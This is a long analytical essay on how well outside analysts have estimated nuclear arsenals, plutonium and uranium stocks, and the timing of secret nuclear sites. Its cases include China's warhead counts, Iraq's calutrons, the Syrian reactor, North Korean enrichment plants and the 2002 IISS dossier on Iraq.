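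Mark Schneider calculates that Russia still has more than 5,000 shorter-range nuclear weapons, based on its claim to have cut them by 75 percent since the Cold War. In 2010 the Federation of American Scientists made a similar estimate of about 5,000 in *Russian Nuclear Weapons Account Falls Short*, where it complained that Russia had given a percentage without a number. The American government has since lowered its estimate from 2,000–4,000 to 1,000–2,000. Schneider also cites officials who expected a Russian force of 8,000 warheads by 2026, far more than Strategic Command reported for that year.

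If Russia had twice as many warheads as the Federation estimates, American intelligence would have to be badly wrong too. That is not absurd, given the Soviet precedent, but he has no direct evidence of the extra warheads. His complaint about false precision is stronger. A figure like 1,794 looks like a count, but Kristensen and colleagues themselves say that it "does not come with a high degree of confidence".

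### China: from 400 to 200, and then to 600

Norris and Kristensen's table gives China 400 warheads for every year from 1994 to 2005 and 200 for 2006. They explained that new information had led them to halve the estimate; China had not scrapped half its arsenal. If 200 was right, their 2005 figure had been about 100 percent too high.

In 2004 the Chinese foreign ministry publicly stated that China had the smallest arsenal of the five recognized nuclear powers. Britain had by then declared fewer than 200 operational warheads. The table still gave China 400 warheads for both 2004 and 2005, twice its figure for Britain. The ministry's statement turned out to be a better guide than the outside estimate, although a government's claims about its own weapons deserve some suspicion.

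American intelligence also projected too many Chinese warheads. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 1984 that China had 150 to 360 warheads and projected more than 800 by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, more than twice the number the Pentagon reported in 2020, as Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) recount in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*.

In 2011 Phillip Karber of Georgetown University and his students made headlines with a study suggesting that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear weapons. The outside estimate at the time was about 240. Karber's team had collected a great deal of material on the tunnels that China's missile force had dug over several decades. Critics accepted that the tunnels existed but objected to the warhead figure for three reasons.

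The first was the supply of bomb material. In *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, Kristensen calculated that 3,000 modern two-stage warheads would require 9 to 12 tons of plutonium and 45 to 75 tons of highly enriched uranium. Outside estimates gave China about 1.8 tons of plutonium, enough for 450 to 600 warheads, and 16 tons of highly enriched uranium, enough for 640 to 1,060. Each warhead needs both, so plutonium set the limit. Jeffrey Lewis, then at the Monterey Institute, made a similar calculation in Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011). Using a leaked American government estimate of 1.7 to 2.8 tons of plutonium and 4 to 8 kilograms per warhead, he calculated that China had probably made at most 375 plutonium weapons in its history, with an extreme upper bound of 700.

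Second, Kristensen pointed out that the study had counted all of China's missiles as nuclear, including short-range types that carry ordinary explosives. The study had also identified a valley near Kunming as a nuclear missile base. He laid a picture of the launch vehicle over a satellite image of the site and found the roads and tunnel entrances too narrow for it. He thought the buildings looked more like a munitions depot.

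Finally, Lewis and his colleague Gregory Kulacki traced the sources of the figure of 2,350 warheads in Karber's presentations. The presentations cited Chinese blog posts, which were discussing an essay that circulated under the name of a student in Singapore. The essay copied a 1995 message on Usenet, an early internet discussion system. The message's anonymous author had invented a list of Chinese bomb-material plants after reading another user's summary of an article in a Hong Kong magazine, *The Trend*. Kulacki went to Hong Kong and found the article. It credited China with six Xia-class missile submarines, which Lewis treated as proof that the article was unreliable.

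The magazine had apparently taken its numbers from a 1986 article by an American, Bradley Hahn, in *Navy International*. Hahn had written that about 44 percent of Chinese warheads were bombs, 34 percent were for strategic missiles, 20 percent were for tactical missiles and 2 percent were mines. The magazine's figures were 40, 34, 25 and 1 percent. The apparently separate Chinese sources were therefore probably all repeating one old American estimate. This is called circular reporting, in which several sources repeat a single claim and a reader mistakes them for independent confirmation. After the criticism, Karber changed his slide to attribute the 2,350 figure to Chinese data from 1995, but Kulacki (2011) found in *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue* that the new reference also led back to *The Trend*.

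The critics were right about the 2011 arsenal. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s, which is close to the critics' figure of 240 and means the estimate of 3,000 was more than ten times too high.

They did not foresee the growth that followed. Kristensen wrote in 2011 that "no vast warhead expansion is in sight". By mid-2024 the Pentagon counted more than 600 warheads, about 400 more than in 2019, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The 2024 DOD China Military Power Report* (2024). Kristensen's own plutonium calculation had allowed for up to 600, so a shortage of material was no reason to rule out a much larger arsenal. He relied instead on a 2009 American intelligence judgment that China probably had enough material for its immediate needs. He also knew that earlier American forecasts of Chinese growth had been what he called "too much too soon".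 Discounting such forecasts had worked well for decades, but it stopped working within about ten years.

The Pentagon was also surprised. In 2020 it expected the Chinese stockpile to double over the following decade, but by its own count the stockpile doubled in about two years. This growth does not vindicate Karber, who had suggested that the extra warheads already existed.

The critics' ceiling was also probably too low. In 2023 the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, estimated that China had about 2.9 tons of plutonium for weapons, roughly 60 percent more than the figure Kristensen had used. The Pentagon says that China has made no large quantities since the early 1990s, so most of the difference must come from better estimates of old production. At 3 to 4 kilograms per warhead, 2.9 tons would be enough for about 725 to 970 warheads, which still rules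 out 3,000. A material ceiling can show that an estimate is far too high even when the ceiling is off by more than a third, but it is a poor way to predict how many weapons a government will choose to build.

Kristensen and colleagues now estimate that China has about 620 warheads, which is close to the Pentagon's estimate. But they can get above 600 from the forces they can see only by assigning up to 160 warheads to China's new missile silos. Without those warheads, the total is about 460. They warn that government and private reports can build on each other's estimates without readers knowing it, and their own figure for China is partly an example of this.

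Their count also includes many warheads for missiles that China is still deploying, which matters for a newer dispute over whether warhead production has slowed. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that it had, though it still expected China to have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). In *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, Mark Schneider (2026) finds the slowdown implausible because China is filling silos and expanding its warhead factories. But if China made many of the warheads before the missiles were ready, it could fill silos while producing fewer new warheads.

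He also cites a 2019 estimate that China had material for 3,878 warheads. Dividing the panel's 2.9 tons of plutonium and 14 tons of uranium among that many warheads would give each about 0.75 kilograms of plutonium and 3.6 kilograms of uranium, a fraction of what Kristensen thought a modern design needs. The 2019 estimate must therefore be based on a far larger stock, designs that use very little material, or both.

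### Stocks of plutonium and uranium

The best-known early attempt to estimate the world's bomb material was a pair of books by David Albright, Frans Berkhout and William Walker. They published the first in 1993 and rewrote nearly all of it for the second in 1997. They describe three ways to estimate a country's military plutonium.

An analyst can estimate a country's plutonium by counting its warheads and multiplying by an assumed amount in each, but this leaves out plutonium in storage. An analyst who knows enough about the reactors can instead calculate how much plutonium they made, as with the small reactor at Yongbyon.

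The remaining method measures krypton-85, a radioactive gas in nuclear fuel that escapes into the air when workers dissolve the fuel to extract plutonium. The gas spreads through the atmosphere and takes 10.8 years to lose half its radioactivity. American intelligence measured the worldwide buildup, subtracted what it thought other countries and civilian plants had released, and attributed the rest to the Soviet military. The resulting plutonium estimate depends on how well analysts know the other sources and on assumptions about how the Soviet reactors ran. It also misses plutonium still inside unprocessed fuel.

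A Princeton group used this method in the mid-1980s to estimate that the Soviet Union had separated 110 tons of plutonium by the end of 1983. Albright and colleagues added a few tons for fuel waiting in storage and 35 tons for later production. The result was close to a separate estimate based on the reactors, and they settled on 145 tons. They then subtracted 10 tons for processing losses and 4 for weapons tests, which left 131 tons.

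Their estimates for the end of 1994, given below, express all uranium as its weapon-grade equivalent and exclude fuel for naval reactors.

| Country | Weapon-grade plutonium, tons | Highly enriched uranium, tons |
|---|---|---|
| Former Soviet Union | 131 ± 25% | 1,050 ± 30% |
| United States | 85 ± 3% | 645 ± 10% |
| France | 5.0 ± 30% | 24 ± 20% |
| China | 4.0 ± 50% | 20 ± 25% |
| Britain | 3.1 ± 20% | 8 ± 25% |

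The American figures have the smallest margins because the United States had begun publishing its own data. For their first book, the authors had calculated American plutonium from the heat output of the reactors. Between 1993 and 1996 the Department of Energy released its production records, followed by a current inventory of 99.5 tons, 85 of them weapon-grade. The second book uses those numbers, so its American plutonium total doesn't test outside methods.

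Even the official records were imperfect. Some old reactor records no longer existed, and the department's total for highly enriched uranium, 994 tons, counted some material twice. In the 1940s, for example, one plant used more than 4 tons of partly enriched uranium to make about 1 ton of weapon-grade uranium. The total included both, which alone made it about 3 tons too high. The department said such further enrichment had happened too often for a simple correction. An outside estimate within a few percent of an official figure may therefore be as accurate as anyone can establish.

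The first book carefully estimated that Britain's reactors at Calder Hall and Chapelcross made 3.2 tons of weapon-grade plutonium between 1956 and 1964. The second book cut this to 2.3 tons, after its authors found a 1971 IAEA publication on how the reactors had operated and talked privately to retired decision makers. By the new figure, the original estimate was 39 percent too high. The authors said that their British totals had nevertheless been "not far off the mark", so other errors must have gone the opposite way.

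In 1996 the American government disclosed that it had acquired 5.4 tons of British plutonium over the years, in exchange for 7.5 tons of highly enriched uranium and a little tritium. The shipments listed in the second book add up to almost exactly 5.4 tons, but its authors already knew the official figure when they published it. As of 1997 the British government had not announced how much plutonium it had produced for weapons.

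There is no official figure for China's plutonium to check estimates against, and outside estimates have varied widely. The 1997 estimate was 4 tons, with a range that started at 2 tons. Kristensen used a figure of about 1.8 tons in 2011, which is below that range, and the panel estimated 2.9 tons in 2023. All three estimates rest on scant information about two reactors that China had shut down long before.

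### North Korea's declaration

In 2008, during negotiations over its nuclear program, North Korea declared its stock of plutonium. Accounts of the declaration put the stock at 30 to 37 kilograms, which can be compared with several earlier outside estimates.

Albright and colleagues estimated that North Korea had produced 25 to 40 kilograms of plutonium by the end of 1994. The reactor then stood idle until 2003. In mid-2005, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated 15 to 38 kilograms, leaving out some fuel for which the Stanford visitors estimated another 10 to 14. Together these estimates come to 25 to 52 kilograms, before subtracting whatever North Korea used in its first nuclear test in 2006. The declared amount is in the lower half of that range.

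The agreement only weakly supports the outside estimates. A declared figure can easily fall within a range whose top is twice its bottom, and North Korea could have read the published estimates before choosing its number. Inspectors never verified the declaration. If North Korea had left out 10 kilograms, enough for two bombs at 4 to 5 kilograms each, its true stock would have been 40 to 47 kilograms, which is also within the outsiders' range.

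## How often and how late were secret nuclear sites found?

Outsiders have rarely been the first to find a secret plant that makes bomb material. Of the ten discoveries in the table below, only the most recent, of a building at Yongbyon, seems to have started with outsiders studying images. The others started with a government, an opposition group, a defector or the country that owned the plant.

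The detection lags are approximate, because analysts reconstructed many of the starting dates from old satellite images or later admissions. *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates* (Burr, 2013) gives the Argentine dates. *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (Froscher, 2019), a history by a former CIA analyst, covers the plutonium plant at Yongbyon.

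| Site | Work began | Foreign governments knew | First correct public identification | Confirmation | Lag | Origin of the find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilcaniyeu, Argentina (enrichment) | 1978 | 1981 | Argentina, November 1983 | Argentina's own announcement | 5 years | Host country |
| Yongbyon, North Korea (plutonium separation) | about 1986 | by 1989 | Press, 1989 | IAEA visit, 1992 | 3 years | Government |
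| Tarmiya, Iraq (enrichment) | late 1980s | 1991 | UN inspectors, mid-1991 | Inspections, 1991 | 3–5 years | Defector and inspectors |
| Libya's centrifuge program | about 1997 | early 2000s | Libya, the US and Britain, December 2003 | IAEA, from December 2003 | 6 years | Governments |
| Natanz, Iran (enrichment) | 2000–01 | by 2002 | Iranian opposition group, August 2002 | IAEA visit, February 2003 | 1–2 years | Opposition group |
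| Al Kibar, Syria (reactor) | 2001 | spring 2007 | Press and the Institute for Science and International Security, October 2007 | IAEA: "very likely" in 2011, firm in 2026 | 6 years | Government leaks |
| Kangson, North Korea (enrichment) | about 2002 | years before 2018 | Outside analysts, 2018 | Partial: photographs, 2024 | about 16 years | Government |
| Fordow, Iran (enrichment) | 2006 or earlier | before 2009 | American, British and French leaders, September 2009 | IAEA visit, October 2009 | 3 years or more | Governments |
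| Yongbyon, first enrichment hall | 2009 | not publicly known | North Korea, November 2010 | Stanford visit, November 2010 | 1.5 years | Host country |
| Yongbyon, new enrichment building | about late 2024 | not publicly known | IAEA and outside analysts, 2025 | Partial: state media photographs | under 1 year | Apparently independent |

The median lag is about three and a half years. Governments often knew well before the public did. American intelligence learned of Argentina's plant two years before Argentina announced it, and watched Kangson for years before outsiders publicly identified it.

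In most of these cases, outsiders worked out a site's purpose or exact location after a tip from someone else. The opposition group that named Natanz called it a fuel production plant. Four months later, the Institute for Science and International Security used commercial images to identify it as a centrifuge plant. Press reports have suggested that Israeli intelligence gave the group its information, so even this tip may have come from a government.

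How a country builds a plant affects how soon outsiders can see it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in Washington explains that Iran built the underground halls at Natanz in an open pit, then covered them. The pit was visible in pictures taken before it was covered. At Fordow, near Qom, Iran tunneled into the side of a mountain, which hid more of the work.

Libya's nuclear program had hardly any buildings to find. Libya bought centrifuges and parts from A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, and much of the equipment was still in crates when it gave the program up. No outside analyst appears to have identified the program before then. During the Cold War, Burr recounts, the CIA judged that Libya was "highly unlikely" to be able to make a nuclear weapon within ten years, citing poor leadership and a shortage of trained people. Libya remained far from a bomb even with Khan's help.

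### Iraq's calutrons

Albright and Hibbs wrote in *Hyping the Iraqi bomb* (March 1991) that, by credible estimates, Iraq would need five to ten years to produce weapon-grade uranium. They were responding to much more alarming claims. President George H. W. Bush had suggested in November 1990 that Iraq could be months from a bomb. William Safire of the *New York Times* had written that Iraq was enriching uranium with 26 centrifuges, and in December 1990 the London *Sunday Times* claimed that Iraq was mass-producing them.

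Albright and Hibbs had good reasons for doubt. American officials who followed the program told them they had seen no intelligence showing that Iraq had even one working centrifuge. Bruno Stemmler, a German engineer who had seen Iraq's results in 1988, described a program far less advanced than newspapers had reported. An official at Urenco, the European company whose centrifuge plans had reached Iraq, said that going from making some parts to making whole centrifuges could take about five years.

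They were largely right about the centrifuges, which inspectors later found to be at an early stage of development. But Iraq had also been working on another way to enrich uranium.

That method is electromagnetic separation. A machine called a calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge and shoots them through a magnetic field, which bends their path. The lighter uranium-235 atoms curve slightly more sharply than the uranium-238 atoms, so the two land in different pockets. In a simple design with a beam radius of one meter, the pockets are only about 1.3 centimeters apart. The United States used calutrons to make the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

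In spring 1991 an Iraqi defector revealed Iraq's calutron program, and that summer UN inspectors found the equipment. Iraq had been installing calutrons at Tarmiya, 40 kilometers northwest of Baghdad, and planned an identical plant at Al Sharqat. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay (1992) wrote that the calutron plant had put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. They estimated that the whole nuclear program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and used equipment and labor worth perhaps $5–10 billion.

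Iraq's calutron program was large, but analysts missed it, mainly because they thought calutrons were obsolete. Each machine separates very little uranium, and workers must stop it often to scrape out the product and clean the tank. Gsponer and Hurni (1995), in *Iraq's calutrons*, calculate that making 50 kilograms of uranium-235 a year takes at least 1,000 machines for the first stage of enrichment and about 300 for the second. The United States declassified most of its calutron research in the 1940s and 1950s because officials thought no country would use the method to make bomb material.

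Calutrons are also made from ordinary parts that physics laboratories use, such as magnets, vacuum pumps, ion sources and high-voltage supplies. Iraq therefore needed fewer of the specialized imports that people were watching for. Albright and Hibbs could follow the centrifuge program through foreign engineers and suppliers, but they learned nothing about calutrons from that evidence.

One outsider, the physicist André Gsponer, had an early clue. In 1979, when he worked at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, an Iraqi engineer came to ask his colleague Klaus Freudenreich how the laboratory had built an unusually large magnet. The engineer said he wanted to store energy, but that would have required a superconducting magnet, and this one wasn't superconducting. Its layout did suit a ring of calutrons, which enrich uranium, and Gsponer concluded that Iraq was probably interested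 in enrichment. The engineer said he had been sent by Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist who had worked with Freudenreich and later led Iraq's bomb program.

Gsponer mentioned Iraq's interest in large magnets in a 1980 draft on the spread of nuclear weapons, but he cut the whole chapter containing it. Reviewers had found the draft too broad, he had no published source for the claim, and he feared for his and his colleagues' safety because Israeli agents had recently attacked Iraq's suppliers. Even the shortened paper struggled to find a publisher. The story became public only in 1995, four years after the inspectors had found the calutrons, so hindsight may have influenced it, though Freudenreich confirmed the circumstances of the visit to a journalist. One visitor's questions about a magnet would still have been weak evidence for a secret factory, and Iraq had not yet built one.

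The figure of 18 to 30 months is disputed too, because it depends on how well an unfinished plant would have worked. Iraq planned 70 large calutrons at Tarmiya. Gsponer and Hurni say that each was to have four beams of 150 milliamperes, which makes 42 amperes in all. A one-ampere beam of uranium carries about 78 kilograms of uranium in a year, of which roughly 0.56 kilograms is uranium-235. If the machines ran 55 percent of the time, the plant would collect at most:

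42 × 0.55 × 0.56 ≈ 13 kilograms of uranium-235 a year

Gsponer and Hurni give a theoretical maximum of about 14 kilograms of uranium-235 a year. The IAEA's standard amount for a first bomb is 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which would contain about 22.5 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90 percent enrichment. Even at the maximum rate, the plant would have needed about 19 months to produce that much, and some of its output would have been only 12 percent enriched. Iraq was still installing the large calutrons when the war began, and it had struggled to develop a reliable ion source. The shorter end of the range therefore assumes that almost everything would have gone well. Iraq could, however, have sped up production by feeding the calutrons partly enriched uranium.

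In September 1991 Albright and Hibbs accepted that Iraq might have been within a few years of a bomb, but they accused American officials of again leaking inflated estimates to journalists. If Davis and Kay were right, the estimate of five to ten years was two to seven times too long. The error was smaller if the calutrons would have had as many problems as new enrichment plants often do, but the war ended the program before anyone could find out.

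Bush's warning turned out to be better founded than his critics thought. His advisers explained at the time that it described a worst case, in which Iraq would build a bomb from the small stock of highly enriched uranium it held under IAEA inspection. They had no new evidence that Iraq was doing so. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had begun a crash effort to use that uranium after invading Kuwait in August 1990. Inspectors accounted for the uranium after the war.

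Government analysts with access to secret information did not do obviously better than outsiders. In January 1991, after a classified briefing, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee said that the government had seriously overestimated Iraq's nuclear capability, but the inspectors found the calutrons a few months later.

### The Syrian reactor

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft bombed a building in eastern Syria, and Israel would not say what it was. Within days, American newspapers quoted unnamed officials who linked the raid to a nuclear project with North Korean help, but some of the best-known outside experts did not believe the claim.

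In Arms Control Wonk's *Did Israel Strike a Syrian Nuclear Facility?* (2007), Jeffrey Lewis wrote of the target of an Israeli airstrike in Syria, "I don't see any reason to believe it was a nuclear weapons facility." He showed how reporters had merged a story about the airstrike with a separate one about Syria's dealings with North Korea. One unnamed expert had claimed that the target was extracting uranium from phosphates, but Lewis said this would have had little relevance to a weapons program. Joseph Cirincione, another prominent arms control expert, called the story "nonsense" and compared it to the selective leaks before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

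In October, after the *New York Times* reported that the target was a partly built reactor like the one at Yongbyon, Lewis doubted that anyone could confidently recognize such a reactor so early in its construction. Arms Control Wonk's *Syrian "Copy" of Yongbyon?* (2007) points out that American satellites saw a reactor vessel at Yongbyon in April 1982, yet that July the CIA described the reactor as a copy of a small Soviet research reactor, unsuited to making plutonium for weapons. The agency corrected itself only in 1984, after satellites had spotted a cooling tower.

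This was a reasonable argument about satellite images, but the American case also rested on dozens of photographs taken on the ground, including some from inside the building. ABC News had reported on such photographs by October 19. Lewis found the network's description technically confused and responded with another post, Arms Control Wonk's *More Syria Nonsense* (2007).

Around the same time, Albright and Brannan (2007), in *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria*, located the building for the Institute for Science and International Security. They had bought a commercial image of a long stretch of the Euphrates, taken on August 10. On the east side they found a tall, square building about 47 meters on each side and roughly 780 meters from the river. What looked like a pump station on the bank could have supplied cooling water. The building's outer walls were about as long as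 those of the Yongbyon reactor, which suggested a heat output of 20 to 25 megawatts, enough to make plutonium for about one bomb a year.

Albright and Brannan wrote that the site "could be" the target and that the building "may" house a reactor. They said the site's purpose would have been very difficult to interpret without the pump station, which did not appear in an older picture on Google Earth. The *Washington Post* showed their images to officials and experts familiar with the site, who thought the match was credible.

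Once news reports gave the Institute's location for the building, others could check it easily. The mapping blog Ogle Earth (2007) found the building by looking seven miles north of a nearby town in Google Earth, which had added new pictures of Syria the day before.

Albright and Brannan identified the site correctly but underestimated how far the work had gone. They thought the building was not complete enough for a definite comparison with Yongbyon. American officials said in April 2008 that Syria had instead hidden the familiar shape with thin outer walls and a false roof (*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*, 2008). The pump house and pipeline had been finished on the outside since early August, and the officials thought the reactor could have started at any time, although weeks or months of testing would probably have come first.

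The briefing also showed how slowly American intelligence had recognized the site. Officials dated nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea to about 1997 and the start of construction to 2001. In 2005 they learned that the two countries had a project in the region, and a search of satellite images found the building, but they could not tell what it was. Ogle Earth (2008), quoting a later report by the Institute, says that American analysts labeled it an "enigma facility". They identified it in spring 2007 from the photographs taken on the ground.

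CIA director Michael Hayden later said that a foreign partner had first identified the building as a reactor. He claimed in a speech (reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar*, 2008) that his analysts would soon have reached the same conclusion, because the cooling pipes laid to the river that spring left little doubt. Lewis was suspicious of this account, and nobody can test it. If Hayden was right, satellite images alone would have given only a few months' warning.

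The IAEA visited the site in June 2008, after Syria had cleared away the remains. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. It cited the building's dimensions, a pumping system able to cool 25 megawatts, and particles of processed uranium. Syria claimed the particles came from Israeli bombs, but they probably did not. The IAEA also used commercial images from 2001 to 2007, so outsiders could have bought pictures of the site for years, but they had no reason to look there until the raid.

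The strongest evidence came after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government. In August 2026, IAEA inspectors returned to the site and visited a second location that Syria's new authorities had identified. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor* reports that they found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal at the second location, 55 tons of it in fuel rods. The IAEA's director general said the reactor had been nearly complete and could have made material for weapons, according to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026).

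The fuel matters because Albright and Brannan could not say in 2007 how Syria would support its reactor. In 2013 the Institute warned that Syria might have about 50 tons of uranium metal, roughly what a reactor like Yongbyon's holds. That was 9 percent below the weight of the fuel rods and about a third below the total. The estimate was good, but outsiders did not publicly establish where the uranium was. The investigation also found that Syria had planned to separate plutonium, although Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* notes there is no public evidence that it did so or that the reactor ever ran.

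### North Korea's photographs and the strikes on Iran

North Korea has revealed its own enrichment plants more than once. In November 2010 it showed visitors from Stanford a modern centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, inside an older building that analysts could already see from above. The North Koreans said work on the hall had started in April 2009. Outsiders had suspected North Korea was enriching uranium, but they had not identified that building as an enrichment site.

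Kangson, built around 2002, took much longer to become public. In May 2018 the Institute for Science and International Security reported, partly from official sources, that North Korea might have an enrichment plant at a place called Kangsong. That July, analysts at the Middlebury Institute and the magazine *The Diplomat* identified a large building near Pyongyang as the site. Some outsiders questioned its function. Olli Heinonen, who once ran the IAEA's inspections, argued on 38 North in 2020 that the building was more likely a workshop for centrifuge parts.

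In September 2024 North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking among rows of centrifuges, but did not say where he was. The IAEA found the hall consistent with the main building at Kangson. That finding supported the 2018 identification and counted against Heinonen's alternative. It does not show when enrichment started there, so the building could have been used first to make parts and later to enrich uranium.

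By comparing the new hall at Yongbyon with the Kangson building, Burkhard and Bridges identified the hall's likely purpose within about a year of the start of work. It also helped that analysts already watched Yongbyon closely. When the Kangson building went up, outsiders had no similar example to compare it with and were not already watching the site closely.

The Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 did not test whether outsiders could find secret nuclear sites, because IAEA inspectors had been visiting the main enrichment plants attacked, Natanz and Fordow, for years. Documents that Israel took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018 are better evidence of how late Fordow was found. They indicate that Iran originally planned the site in the early 2000s as a plant for weapon-grade uranium. Satellite images show some construction there between 2002 and 2004, so the lag between the start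 of construction and discovery may have been as long as seven years.

On June 12, 2025, the day before Israel's first attack, Iran announced that it had built another enrichment site, which inspectors had not visited when the war began. Outside claims about other undeclared Iranian sites also remain hard to judge as right or wrong. In September 2026 the IAEA still could not resolve its own questions about such sites, according to Ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* (2026).

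### How much could stay hidden

In 2005 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, estimated how much a country could hide even if it had agreed to declare everything and admit inspectors. The committee's *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* treats existing stocks and new production separately because stocks are much easier to hide.

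A warhead or a container of plutonium is small, needs little attention, and gives off radiation that a detector can pick up only within about 100 meters. A house-sized building could hold hundreds of weapons. Inspectors would therefore depend heavily on informants and on comparing the country's declared stock with records of what its plants produced.

The committee thought that such accounting could be accurate to within about 2 percent for plutonium and 4 percent for highly enriched uranium at best. It took about a fifth of that uncertainty as the amount a country could hide with confidence. Suppose a country has 100 tons of material, and inspectors can estimate the total to within 2 tons with 95 percent confidence. If the country hides 0.4 tons, its declaration has a 94 percent chance of falling within the inspectors' range, but if it hides the full 2 tons, the chance drops to 50 percent.

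On that basis it judged that Russia and the United States could each conceal enough material for several hundred weapons. Britain, France and China could conceal enough for one or two dozen, and India, Israel and Pakistan enough for one or two. Accounting for the material is hard even when a country cooperates fully. After South Africa gave up its six bombs, the IAEA examined production records, interviewed staff and measured samples of waste. It could only confirm the stock of highly enriched uranium to within about 25 kilograms, or 5 percent, which is about the amount the agency considers enough for a first bomb.

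New production is easier to find, but the difficulty depends on the method. A reactor that makes plutonium for ten bombs a year produces about 250 megawatts of heat, which satellites can detect. A centrifuge plant with the same bomb output needs about 10,000 square meters of floor and 300 kilowatts of electricity, roughly what many large commercial buildings use. The committee cites an IAEA study in which 26 air-sampling stations could detect a secret plutonium separation plant across the relevant part of a large area of the Middle East, but a centrifuge plant in only a tiny fraction of it. Eight of the ten finds in the table above involve enrichment.

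The committee nevertheless concluded that a whole weapons program "very likely would not escape early detection". A complete program needs mines, chemical plants and hundreds of workers, any of whom might talk. The committee wrote that in every known case, American intelligence had learned of a country's weapons effort well before that country had a bomb.

That judgment is about governments, and it uses a fairly generous standard. Knowing that a program exists is easier than knowing where its plants are or when they will be ready. American analysts identified China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before China's first nuclear test, but thought the plant probably could not make weapon-grade uranium before 1965. China's first test, in October 1964, used a uranium bomb. The committee also counts Iraq as part of the good record because the United States identified and destroyed key facilities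 in 1991, although inspectors found the calutron program only after the war.

When the committee published its estimate, the Syrian reactor building was already standing, but American analysts had not recognized it as a reactor. Kangson was also standing, and its name did not become public until thirteen years later. Syria does not contradict the committee's conclusion, because Israel identified the reactor before it started operating, though perhaps only a few months before.

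Ten finds are too few to give a reliable detection rate, especially since four are in North Korea and two in Iran. The average lag is nearly five years with Kangson and about three and a half without it. Both averages leave out the sites that nobody has found, whose lags are still growing.

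## When did outsiders report nuclear programs that were not there?

Outsiders have also reported weapons that don't exist, as Karber did with his 3,000 Chinese warheads. The most consequential nuclear false alarm concerned Iraq in 2002, when the American and British governments argued that Saddam Hussein was trying to build a bomb. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), Britain's official investigation of the war, concluded that Iraq had no nuclear weapons program "in any meaningful sense". Several well-known outside experts were more careful than the governments, but officials used one outside estimate to support their case.

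UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, so by 2002 everyone was working from old information. The IAEA kept studying satellite images but called this "no substitute for on-site inspections" (IAEA, 2003).

### The estimate of September 9

On September 9, 2002, the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. The institute's director, John Chipman, said in the launch press statement, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*, that former inspectors had helped write the first drafts and that the work had taken eight weeks.

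According to the nuclear estimate, Iraq had no plants that could make enough fissile material for a weapon and would need several years and extensive foreign help to build them. But if it obtained fissile material from abroad, it could assemble nuclear weapons within months.

In the full dossier, the IISS was more cautious about the second part. Its estimate, as quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, was "perhaps in a matter of months." The IISS based this on what it called a "plausible assumption" that Iraq's designers had continued from where they stood in 1991 and had finished preparing to build a weapon.

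The estimate depended on that assumption because a bomb needs much more than fissile material. Its builders must cast and machine the metal core, shape explosives that squeeze it evenly, make electronics that fire all the explosives together, and supply a burst of neutrons to start the chain reaction. A few months is enough only if nearly all of this is ready. Chipman said that Iraq "could have completed" the necessary modeling and testing, but the dossier's estimate was based on the assumption that it had.

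After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched Iraq for banned weapons and questioned the scientists who had worked on them. In its 2004 report, the group judged that Iraq had done no nuclear weapon design since 1991. Iraq's weapons work was not very advanced even then. Its engineers had only just begun casting uranium metal, and their pieces contained holes and impurities. They had finished one set of firing electronics and never completed a second.

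The search team could not account for missing drawings of molds for the explosives, and looting kept it from establishing what one industrial complex had been used for. It also did not estimate how long Iraq would have needed to build a weapon if it had obtained material from abroad, so although "within months" was probably too short, nobody can say by how much.

### How readers lose a condition

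The IISS estimated how soon Iraq could build a bomb if it obtained fissile material. Iraq never obtained the material, so events did not test the estimate. The estimate was still weak because it relied on design work that Iraq had not done.

A reader can turn a conditional claim into a forecast only by multiplying its probability by the chance that the condition will be met. Suppose Iraq had a 5 percent chance of acquiring enough material in the next year, and an 80 percent chance of then building a bomb within months. The chance of a bomb by this route would be 4 percent. A reader who forgot the condition would put it at 80 percent, twenty times too high. Chipman's statement included no estimate of how likely Iraq was to get the material, so readers had to guess the more important of the two numbers.

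The qualifications disappeared gradually. Chipman's summary of the nuclear findings left out the dossier's "perhaps" and did not explain that the figure rested on an assumption. CNN viewers heard him state the condition live, but when the anchor broke in a few minutes later, she described his subject as "Iraq's nuclear and chemical weapons capability" (CNN's *IISS Releases Report on Iraq*, 2002). Three days after the launch, the State Department cited the estimate as the conclusion of an independent research organization. According to *Claims and evaluations of Iraq's proscribed weapons*, the department kept the "if" but gave the time only as "within months".

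On September 24 the British government published its own dossier, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Near the top of the summary, the government praised the IISS report as "independent and well-researched" and repeated the report's estimate that Iraq could build a bomb "within months of obtaining fissile material" abroad. This wording keeps the condition but drops the "if", so it sounds as though Iraq was expected to obtain the material.

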